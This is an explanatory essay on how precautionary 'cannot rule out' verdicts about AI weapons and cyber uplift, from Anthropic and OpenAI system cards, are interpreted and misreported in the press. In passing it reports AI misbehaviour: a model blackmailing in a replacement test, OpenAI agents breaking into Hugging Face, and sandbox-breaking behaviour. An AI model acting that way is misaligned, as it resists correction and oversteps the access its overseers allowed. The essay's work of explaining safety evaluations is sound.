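# How journalists and policymakers read "cannot rule out" findings about AI weapons uplift

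## What a "cannot rule out" verdict says

Before releasing large AI models, companies test whether the models could help people make biological, chemical and other mass-casualty weapons. They publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model. Some results are clear. Since 2025, though, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have also reported that they could not determine whether a model would help people make such weapons, and that they added safeguards as a precaution. Journalists, lawmakers and campaigners have interpreted this finding in conflicting ways. Some treat it as confirmation of a dangerous ability and some as a company promoting its own product, while others take studies that found little or no help from AI as evidence that there is no danger. Most of these readings rest on a few sentences and on tests that measure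 less than many readers suppose.

### The verdicts of 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had. It called this a "precautionary and provisional action", as quoted in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the higher standard, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded after further testing that the model had not passed the threshold. In its longer report on the protections, Anthropic explained that Opus 4 had clearly outscored its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the company's key tests, so it "could not rule out the need" for the higher standard.

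OpenAI reached a similar position on July 17, 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Three weeks later, OpenAI repeated the sentence almost word for word in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) about gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before it answers.

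The two formulas differ slightly. A developer can lack "definitive evidence" of a danger it thinks quite likely, or be unable to rule out one it thinks remote. Neither company gave a probability, so a reader cannot tell whether it meant five per cent or fifty. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a September post about large language models (LLMs), does place the subject among "low-probability/high-impact scenarios", but that describes the likelihood of a catastrophe. Anthropic gave no estimate of how likely it was that Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

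### Uplift and thresholds

The companies could not settle a question about uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available help, such as a search engine. The comparison matters because models learn biology from papers, books and online discussions that people can also read themselves. A model that only repeats what a patient person would find online provides almost no uplift, however expert it sounds.

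A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a developer defines in advance and that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The relevant one is High capability, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological or chemical harm.

Anthropic's equivalent document is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls one set of protections AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Under the baseline, ASL-2, Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and guards their weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model) against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds classifiers, separate programs that monitor requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. It also adds more than 100 security controls, mainly against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic intends the classifiers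 to block extended help with a weapons project, not single facts that anyone can look up. It later described the standard as primarily about threat actors with relatively modest resources and expertise.

Anthropic's policy requires the higher standard if models reach the relevant thresholds, and also "if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them", so doubt alone is enough. On a plain reading, then, the protections on Opus 4 followed from the rule as much as from any special caution, although Anthropic presents the decision as proactive. Either way, an outsider can't tell from a model's ASL-3 protections whether the model is dangerous or merely hard to clear.

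### Rule-out tests and rule-in tests

A rule-out test measures an ability that any dangerous model would need. If a model cannot explain why a routine laboratory procedure went wrong, it is very unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through a difficult one, so the developer can conclude that it is below the threshold. Passing the test proves very little, because a model can answer many biology questions correctly and still be no use to a would-be attacker. A rule-in test has to resemble the real harm so closely that success would establish the danger. For example, it might test whether beginners with the model can complete laboratory work that beginners with a search engine cannot. A model that fails such a demanding test could still be dangerous.

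OpenAI tested several models, including ChatGPT agent, on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity group. All of them, even the older GPT-4o, beat the average human score of 40 per cent, so this test could no longer help rule out risk. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median of a panel of PhD scientists, which was 42 per cent. On multiple-choice questions about the field's unwritten know-how, every model beat a strong individual expert (63 per cent), but none reached the experts' consensus score (80 per cent). Readers could cite these mixed results as evidence either that ChatGPT agent is safe or that it is dangerous.

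The scores can understate or overstate a model's ability. OpenAI calls its evaluations a lower bound, since better prompting or further training might draw out more ability than its testers did. A model that can browse the web, however, may score well by looking up answers, without having the ability under test.

OpenAI also asked seven biosafety and biosecurity specialists to spend three to five hours with a version of the model that had its refusals removed. They saw substantial uplift for graduate students and for researchers with laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skill and judgment, and that the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back months of work and thousands of dollars. The High threshold concerns novices, so the clearest signs of help were for people it does not cover, though the specialists did worry about a resourceful,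 persistent novice. OpenAI said that accumulated gains informed its decision. Its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High capability, and it believed that new gains, though each looked minor, could together bring a model to that level.

Nobody can run the test that would conclusively show that an AI model helps people build weapons, because it would mean recruiting untrained people to obtain, produce and release a real one. Researchers instead test steps separately, use harmless materials, shorten the time to hours or weeks, and often have people write a plan rather than carry one out. Each substitution makes the test less like the real attack that people worry about.

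Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers knowledge questions, computational biology tasks and probing by outside experts, but its most direct test of uplift was a planning exercise. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. This is evidence of uplift in planning, but Anthropic calls such trials "imperfect proxies" because a real attempt also depends on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

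Anthropic also ran a laboratory pilot in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic biology protocols. It found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet. The pilot was therefore slightly reassuring about AI, but it also cast a little doubt on the barrier many experts had counted on, that novices fail because laboratory skill is hard to put into words. Eight people are too few to show much about either point, as Anthropic also concluded.

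A developer testing whether a model has crossed a threshold can reach one of three verdicts. It can find that the model has crossed, which requires something close to a rule-in test. It can find that the model has not crossed, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 3.7. That requires either a rule-out test that the model fails or a trial precise enough to exclude a large effect. Otherwise, the developer cannot rule the ability out. This third verdict is common because models pass more rule-out tests as they improve, while ethical and legal constraints keep developers from running the rule-in test that would settle the matter. When the developer then treats the model as if it had crossed, which is called a precautionary designation, users see much the same safeguards as they would if the danger were proven.

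### Why a null result may settle nothing

Uplift trials often end in a null result, meaning that the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The meaning of a null result depends on the confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data, but people tend to hear it as "the AI did not help".

In an invented example, a developer sets its threshold at fivefold uplift. A model crosses it if novices with the model succeed at some task five times as often as novices with a search engine. An uplift of 1 would mean that both groups succeed equally often. Two teams run trials.

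| Invented trial | Estimated uplift | 95% confidence interval | Compatible with no uplift (1×)? | Compatible with the threshold (5×)? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5× | 0.7 to 3.2 | Yes | No | Not crossed |
| B | 2.5× | 0.8 to 7.8 | Yes | Yes | Cannot rule out |

Both intervals contain 1, so neither trial has a statistically significant result, and a reporter could truthfully write "no significant uplift" about either. The developer, however, wants to know whether the data exclude fivefold uplift. Trial A's data do, because its interval stops at 3.2, but trial B's don't, because its interval runs to 7.8. For trial B, "no significant effect" and "cannot rule out fivefold uplift" are both true, because the first compares the data with no uplift and the second compares them with the danger threshold.

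If trial B had four times as many participants and the same estimate of 2.5, its interval would shrink to roughly 1.4 to 4.4. The uplift would then be statistically significant, and the model would be below the threshold. A reader who took the small trial to mean "AI does not help" and the large one to mean "AI helps" would be wrong about which result is more reassuring on the threshold, because only the large trial gives the developer grounds to clear the model.

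In practice, OpenAI's definition puts no number on "meaningfully help", so somebody has to judge where the danger threshold is before anyone can check whether an interval reaches it. OpenAI also cautions that its usual method, which resamples a model's repeated attempts at the same problems, can understate the uncertainty when there are few problems. The resulting interval can be too narrow and make a model look cleared when the correct verdict is "cannot rule out". Even a sound interval applies only to the task, participants and model version in the trial. Anthropic's laboratory pilot had eight participants, and a trial that small would be consistent with almost any effect. That is why the company could report no evidence of uplift and still say that the study "did not provide strong evidence one way or another".

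### The verdicts in late 2026

Anthropic now uses two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. Under the definition reproduced in *CB Threat Models*, a page of notes on the company's policy, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and deploy them with potentially catastrophic results. According to the same notes, Claude Mythos Preview, assessed in April 2026, had likely crossed CB-1. It was the first model Anthropic assessed under a version of the policy that, as the companion page *Section 2* summarises it, puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall judgment of risk.

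Since then, Anthropic has judged that its strongest models reach CB-1 but not CB-2. The company releases its top model under two names, Fable for the general public, with strict safeguards, and Mythos for approved organisations, with looser ones. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described the negative judgment on CB-2 as much less clear than for previous models, and stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July. In early September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again placed the new model below CB-2, with some uncertainty. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explained that the model shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and that these limit its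 ability to substitute for scarce human expertise.

Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but complained that outsiders do not know what kind of score would have changed the decision. The results he quotes are as mixed as those of 2025. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said the same. Yet no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility,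 and Anthropic described the model's failures of judgment as subtle but pervasive.

"Not CB-2" is also a narrower claim than it sounds. Anthropic reworded the threshold in 2026, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company policies. The earlier text was about assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new text, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but a model can now give significant uplift and still fall short of CB-2, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, her account of the company's August Risk Report.

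None of this confirms the May 2025 finding, because the CB-1 verdicts are about models that Anthropic assessed in 2026, and a newer model's abilities are no evidence that Opus 4 had them. Anthropic has also not since cleared Opus 4 on the original question. In September 2026 it did say that older models such as Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not been capable enough to help a skilled user meaningfully with dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. But the doubt in 2025 was about people with basic scientific training, who have far more to gain from a competent assistant than a specialist does, so a model could help them even if it were useless to a specialist.

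## The case for treating the verdict as a warning

Anthropic put its stricter protections on Opus 4 before it knew what the model could do, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent two months later. Defenders of those decisions think the public should take the verdicts seriously for the same reason the companies acted on them: if the danger is real, millions of people could die, and safeguards added afterwards would be useless.

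### The reasons the companies gave

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine in Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that if the company was unsure whether it could exclude the risk of a model helping "a novice terrorist", it wanted to "bias towards caution". He claimed only that Opus 4 was close enough to being risky that the company could not rule it out. He was most concerned about scale, because a terrorist using other methods might kill ten people or a hundred, whereas COVID had killed millions. By Perrigo's account, Kaplan also conceded that a single attacker who got past the safeguards could be enough.

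Kaplan wanted the precaution to be narrow. Anthropic concentrated on weapons that might start a pandemic and did not try to block every lesser misuse, partly to avoid inconveniencing customers. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic added that launching under the higher standard let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them. A company that waited for proof would have to do that work while a dangerous model was already in use.

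*OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) quotes social media remarks in which Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, made a similar case about ChatGPT agent. He wrote that OpenAI could not "say for sure" that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but he called the risk "very real". He also wrote that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". These statements are consistent because a chance of harm can be worth worrying about even when the ability to cause it is unproven.

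Barak argued that the chance was more than a bare possibility. Materials are less of a barrier to making a biological weapon than a nuclear one, so preventing one depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He thought that ChatGPT agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap by giving advice closer to an expert's. He wrote that the claim that models only repeat what a search engine finds may have been true in 2024 but no longer was. His argument is weaker on laboratory skill, which the specialists OpenAI consulted thought beginners would still need.

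The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, approved of OpenAI's choice of the High classification. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, its consultant Nikki Teran praised the company for making that choice "even without definitive evidence of risk" and called this kind of precaution essential with emerging technologies. She also noted OpenAI's finding that making a weapon would take weeks or months of sustained questions, which gives a monitoring system time to detect them. But she still wanted to know how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), how OpenAI would vet researchers who ask for more access, and how quickly it would catch misuse.

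Other readers took the verdict as a warning about the companies as well as the models. In *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the newsletter Transformer concluded that AI systems may now pose a serious biological risk if developers leave out safeguards, and that the public is relying on the companies' goodwill to include them. A reader can share that concern without being certain that ChatGPT agent could help a novice.

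### The arithmetic of acting early

Neither Kaplan nor Barak gave figures, but their reasoning fits a standard rule for decisions under uncertainty: take a precaution when the probability of the harm it would prevent (*p*), multiplied by the size of that harm (*H*), exceeds the cost of the precaution (*C*). This is equivalent to acting when *p* > *C* / *H*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a harm of $1 trillion. The safeguards are worth their cost if the probability of that harm is above one in 20,000 ($50 million divided by $1 trillion). At a probability of 1 per cent, the expected harm is $10 billion, 200 times the cost of the safeguards.

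The *p* in this rule is the probability that the safeguards prevent a catastrophe. It is much lower than the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, because someone must also attempt an attack that would succeed only with the model's help, and the safeguards must stop it. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of such an attack if the model has the ability, and the safeguards would stop half of these attacks. The case for acting then depends on how likely the developer thinks it is that the model has the ability.

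| Chance that the model has the ability | Chance that safeguards prevent a catastrophe | Expected harm prevented | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0025% | $25 million | No |
| 1% | 0.005% | $50 million | Break-even |
| 10% | 0.05% | $500 million | Yes, ten times over |
| 50% | 0.25% | $2.5 billion | Yes, fifty times over |

In the third row, the developer puts the chance that the model has the ability at only one in ten. Leaving out the safeguards would still be a serious mistake, because their expected benefit is ten times their cost. A precaution can therefore be right even if the ability it guards against probably does not exist, and later finding that the ability is absent does not show that the developer was wrong to act.

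On these figures, an outsider can infer from safeguards only that the developer puts the chance above about 1 per cent. For this decision, a developer whose estimate is well above that threshold has little reason to pay for an expensive test unless the result might bring the estimate below it.

### Two objections

Critics can object that the rule justifies almost any precaution if the imagined harm is large enough. If the harm in the example were $100 trillion, the break-even probability would fall to one in two million. No uplift trial could show that the danger is less likely than that, so a developer who followed the rule would never clear a model and would keep adding restrictions until the model was useless.

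Part of the reply is that the cost of a precaution must include the benefits it prevents. Nolan notes that the abilities that worry biosecurity experts could also produce life-saving medical breakthroughs. If safeguards that block biologists had a 0.01 per cent chance of preventing a treatment worth $1 trillion, that would add $100 million to the $50 million cost and triple the probability needed to justify them. Because the stakes are large on both sides, the rule doesn't always favour restriction, and narrow safeguards of the kind Kaplan described are easier to justify than broad ones.

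Developers also stop short of the strictest precautions in practice. OpenAI has a level above High, called Critical, for worse harms. In biology, it means helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or completing the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model fell below the threshold on all four tests in the company's new set for Critical, and OpenAI did not apply that level. The company was responding to test results rather than to how bad the worst case would be. The objection still has some force, because OpenAI described the thresholds as preliminary and said they were difficult to set for three of the four tests, for which it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

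Another worry is that a warning loses its force when it is repeated without an incident. OpenAI said in June 2025 that it expected its forthcoming models to reach a high level of biological risk, as Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). It then issued precautionary verdicts on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and another on GPT-6 Astra more than a year later. Transformer points out in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that such warnings rest on limited evidence and that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened, which is why informed people still disagree about how worried to be.

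The lack of an attack is weaker evidence against the warning than it seems. If the chance of an attack were 1 per cent a year, which would be alarming for an event that could kill millions, there would still be an 86 per cent chance of fifteen years passing without one. Safeguards may also have helped prevent one. But if defenders of the warning credit the safeguards for every quiet year, and would treat an attack as confirmation, no event could refute the warning. The evidence then has to come from tests, and developers have to be willing to change a verdict when the tests justify it. Otherwise people are likely to stop listening, whatever the actual risk.

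### GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks

In cybersecurity, OpenAI did replace "cannot rule out" with a firm designation of the same model. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars OpenAI from releasing a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and requires safeguards on a Critical model even during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's makers) of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

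On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had concluded this the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of preliminary tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and said it was applying "the same principle" as in June 2025, when its models were approaching High capability in biology.

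Acting on the doubt delayed OpenAI's training and used a lot of computing power. When OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on August 18, it still said only that Astra may have reached Critical. By then it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It estimated that monitoring took up roughly 20 per cent of the computing power being monitored. These measures were also partly a response to an earlier incident in which other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

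OpenAI gave its firm verdict on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). It wrote that it had "gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations" since the earlier assessment, and now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, dropped the word "believe" when she told reporters that Astra can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without human direction, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

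OpenAI's account of the tests supports its claim to have new evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but the company suspected that some of those flaws had appeared in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent ones. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two zero-days in the process. OpenAI's security experts also set Astra to attack a widely used, well-defended browser and a similarly popular and well-defended operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. According to the system card, Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual defences, and another 12 hours to do the same on the official release. It gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account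 within 12 hours.

The September verdict was therefore based on something close to a rule-in test, and OpenAI did not describe it as precautionary. It still involved judgment, because OpenAI defines the threshold by "many" hardened systems and its experts tested two. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The announcement does not date the individual tests, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of what it learned after August 7.

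A later independent test supported the same conclusion. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the UK's AI Security Institute ran Astra on its hardest simulated company network. Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. But a set-up error started the models further inside the network than the researchers intended, so the result is better evidence that Astra greatly improved on the older model than that it reached the Critical threshold.

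Astra is the best available example for people who read these verdicts as warnings. If OpenAI had waited for the firmer evidence, it would have spent 25 more days developing a model with Critical abilities under weaker controls. But it is only one case, and it comes from a field where developers can find out whether a model has the abilities in question.

### Why the cyber result does not carry over to biology

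A company can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated computer, watch whether the attack works, and report the flaw to the browser's makers. This test harms no one and closely resembles a real attack, but there is no safe way to run the equivalent test with a biological weapon. Astra's success at breaking into software is no evidence that it can guide a novice through laboratory work, and one confirmed cyber warning does not make the biology warnings more likely to be true.

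The summary of OpenAI's Astra system card says that Astra "reaches" Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, as if the company had established both. But the biology section explains that OpenAI is treating the model as High as a precaution. The summary for the successor model, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, again uses a single verb, "meet", for both classifications.

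OpenAI also scored Astra cautiously. It gave the model four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting and, because the model refuses some questions, counted each refusal as correct to get an upper bound. Scored this way, Astra passed the company's indicative threshold on three of the four tests. Without the adjustment it passed only two, because its score on a test of unwritten know-how fell from 90 per cent to 63, below the threshold of 80. OpenAI thinks that two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative, and says that laboratory uplift studies may ultimately change its conclusion.

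## The charge that coverage turns precaution into proof

OpenAI's summary of its Astra tests used the same verb for an ability the company had demonstrated and for one it had only failed to rule out. Reporters on a deadline probably do the same at times, but critics charge that they do it habitually, so that the public mistakes a company's uncertainty about a danger for evidence of it.

The headlines compared here are a chosen set that includes both bad and good examples. They can show how a precaution comes to be reported as proof and who makes that change, but not how often it happens. Measuring that would require a complete archive of the coverage of each verdict and several people judging every headline independently.

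### Ten headlines beside the verdicts

Some headlines dropped the uncertainty. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) has only "might raise" in its first sentence. iClarified's *OpenAI's Astra Model Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold, Prompting Safety Pause* (2026) is about a threshold that OpenAI could not rule out. *Anthropic's new AI makes it easier for terrorists to create bioweapons*, an issue of Coffey's campaigning newsletter, has no qualifier in its title.

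Other coverage changed the companies' claims in different ways. The headline of Pastor's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail*, written for the technology site Xataka On, goes on to describe the AI models as creating biological weapons, although Anthropic was worried about people getting help from a model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* (2025) omits the precaution. Leong's *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (2026) attributes to users an intention that Anthropic could not establish.

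Two headlines in the set were accurate: The Decoder's *Anthropic introduces Claude 4 models and activates strict safety standards* and Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The table also includes Perrigo's story in Time and Nolan's in Fortune.

| Source | Words in the headline | The developer's position | What changed | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
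| Perrigo, Time | "Triggers Stricter Safeguards" | Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required them | Nothing | Nobody |
| The Decoder | "activates strict safety standards" | As above | Nothing | Nobody |
| Pastor, Xataka On | "AI Models Could Blackmail and Create Biological Weapons" | As above | The subject: the model makes the weapon | The outlet |
| Coffey | "makes it easier for terrorists to create bioweapons" | As above | The verb; no precaution | Coffey |
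| Nolan, Fortune | "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development" | OpenAI did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could | The verb; no precaution | Fortune, after OpenAI staff had dropped "treat" |
| Semafor | "raises bioterror risk" | As above | The verb; no mention of the condition "without safeguards" | Semafor |
| IBTimes UK | "Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk" | OpenAI "decided to treat this launch as High capability" | "Treat as" became "classifies", and capability became risk | OpenAI staff |
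| iClarified | "Hits 'Critical' Cybersecurity Threshold" | "we cannot rule out" the Critical level | The verb | iClarified |
| Reuters | "flags possible critical cybersecurity risk" | As above | Nothing | Nobody |
| Leong, HotHardware | "Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons" | Anthropic could not "assert that they intended harm" | An added intention; no "possible" | HotHardware |

### Claude Opus 4

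The most frightening words in the coverage of Opus 4 came from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist. He told Time that someone could try to make "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible". The rationale that Anthropic published the same day names no disease. It discusses whether Opus 4 needed the higher protections and the company's freedom under its own rules to apply them early. The accounts are compatible, since both leave open whether Opus 4 could help someone make such a weapon, but only Kaplan's gave readers a pandemic to picture.

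Perrigo preserved Kaplan's uncertainty. He put "might" in his first sentence, reported that Anthropic was not certain, and quoted Kaplan's statement that the company was "not claiming affirmatively" that the model was risky. But his first sentence broadened the subject from Opus 4 to "today's newest AI models."

The more vivid account also came out first. According to Obsolete, Time published the interview online on the morning of the launch, took it down, and restored it at about 9:45 Pacific time, shortly after Anthropic released its announcement. Anyone who read the first version saw Kaplan's comments about an engineered virus before Anthropic had publicly called its decision "precautionary and provisional".

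Coffey's newsletter dropped the hedge that Kaplan and Perrigo had both kept. She took the remark from a newsletter by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, which had taken it from Time. Perrigo had written that models "might be capable of helping would-be terrorists create bioweapons or engineer a pandemic". Coffey's full headline ends almost identically, but it replaces "might be capable of helping" with "makes it easier". She introduced the news as a prediction that had "quickly become a reality".

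Reporters also left out that Opus 4's classification was a precaution when weapons risk was not their main subject. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) is mostly about the model's behaviour in a test where it faced replacement. It covers the weapons verdict in a few lines, saying that Anthropic is "classifying" Opus 4 as a Level 3, "meaning it poses 'significantly higher risk.'" The story never mentions that Anthropic had yet to decide whether the model needed that level.

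A month later, Nolan (2025) used Opus 4 as background in *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk*. She wrote that models at the third level "meet more dangerous capability thresholds" and are powerful enough to pose significant risks. It is easier to fit the level into one sentence than the reason for it, but a reporter can include both. Axios's own June story on OpenAI mentioned "fresh precautions" and "potential risk" in a single sentence.

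Anthropic had made this mistake easier by changing what its levels mean. Pastor's list gives the older meaning, in which ASL-3 is a class of systems that significantly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. A spokesperson pointed Obsolete to Anthropic's October 2024 policy revision, under which the levels correspond to increasingly strict safety measures, so a Level 3 model may or may not be dangerous. Axios' sentence is a reasonable reading of the older meaning.

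Even careful writers struggled with this distinction. Obsolete describes Opus 4 as "reaching ASL-3" in one paragraph and Anthropic as "treating" it as an ASL-3 model in another. One reader commented that they were confused about how the company told the two apart.

NBC DFW, NBC's Dallas-Fort Worth station, stayed closest to Anthropic's text. One of the three summary points at the top of its report says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the benchmark "but was taking precautions", and the third paragraph repeats this. The report relied on Anthropic's blog post for this finding and quoted Kaplan only on how models can go wrong during complex tasks. The Decoder also reported that it remained unclear whether Opus 4 strictly required the safeguards.

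Accurate coverage can still leave readers badly informed. The headline of Crouse (2025), *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, correctly implies that the protections came before any proof that they were needed. But someone who read only the headline would learn that Anthropic was careful, not that test results had worried it.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI and its researchers used different verbs for the company's decision on ChatGPT agent, and the difference is important. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat" the model as High capability, and it used "treat" again for GPT-5. On social media, Barak called ChatGPT agent the first model "we classified as 'High' capability for biorisk", and his colleague Keren Gu also wrote "classified". Both posts appear in *GPT Agent Is Standing By*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

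Gu's version was more careful. She explained that OpenAI applies the label "even if risk isn't certain" and repeated the company's admission in the card that it lacked definitive evidence. Barak also admitted that OpenAI could not be sure, but he called the risk "very real", which is stronger than the formal finding.

Without the word "treat", it is easy to conclude wrongly that ChatGPT agent can help a novice, because OpenAI defines High capability as the ability to help a novice meaningfully and has classified the agent as High. Nolan drew this conclusion in the second paragraph of her Fortune story, where she wrote that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Further down, she reported Barak's uncertainty, OpenAI's "precautionary approach" and Gu's admission about the evidence, but the headline includes only the claim.

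Nolan may not have written that headline, since editors write them at many outlets. Whoever did reported that OpenAI had warned that the model "has the ability", although OpenAI had written that it did not have definitive evidence of this. OpenAI's staff made the mistake easier by dropping the word "treat", but they still expressed doubt, so Fortune bears most of the responsibility.

Semafor published a much shorter item and quoted OpenAI selectively. It reported that OpenAI was treating the model as High because it could potentially "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm". In OpenAI's card, those words follow "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could". Semafor's "could potentially" presents the harm as a possibility, but its readers cannot tell that OpenAI had looked for evidence and found it inconclusive.

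Semafor also added its own example, "designing a virus". OpenAI had asked biosecurity and chemistry experts at Signature Science, a national security company, to test whether the model could help create new biological threats. They found no significant uplift in designing novel, feasible and dangerous threats. At the High level, OpenAI was concerned that beginners might make threats already known to experts.

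The headline also omits that OpenAI's threshold applies to a model before any safeguards, while the product it released had them. Even a firm finding of High capability would not have shown that the release raised the risk of bioterrorism, because that also depends on how well the safeguards work.

Semafor cites Transformer, whose report opens with the same fragment of OpenAI's sentence, preceded by the word "might". Transformer prints the full sentence a few paragraphs later, so its readers could correct their first impression.

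The IBTimes UK article was less accurate than its headline. The headline used Barak's and Gu's own word, "classifies," and Barak's word "bio-risk." But the article said there was no direct evidence that the model "has enabled" severe biological harm, whereas OpenAI had written that it lacked definitive evidence that the model *could* help cause such harm. IBTimes UK's wording suggests that the model has this ability and nobody has used it yet. The article also quoted Barak's most confident sentences without his admission of uncertainty.

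The article then claims that internal tests and external audits "confirmed" the model's ability to give step-by-step help that could simplify making a biological threat. The external results were more mixed. In SecureBio's tests, ChatGPT agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 1.5. But ChatGPT agent failed on a set of hard virology questions, as o3 had.

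OpenAI's forecast the month before did make a claim about what would happen. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, told Axios that it expected "some of the successors" of o3 to reach the High level. The headline on Nolan's June story, that future models "will have a higher risk", omits both "some" and "expected". eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* slightly understates the forecast, which was stronger than "may".

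Axios called the riskier models "imminent", although OpenAI had given no exact date. The description proved accurate, as ChatGPT agent came out 29 days later. Heidecke's expectation is harder to judge, because OpenAI treated the new model as High without establishing that it had reached that level.

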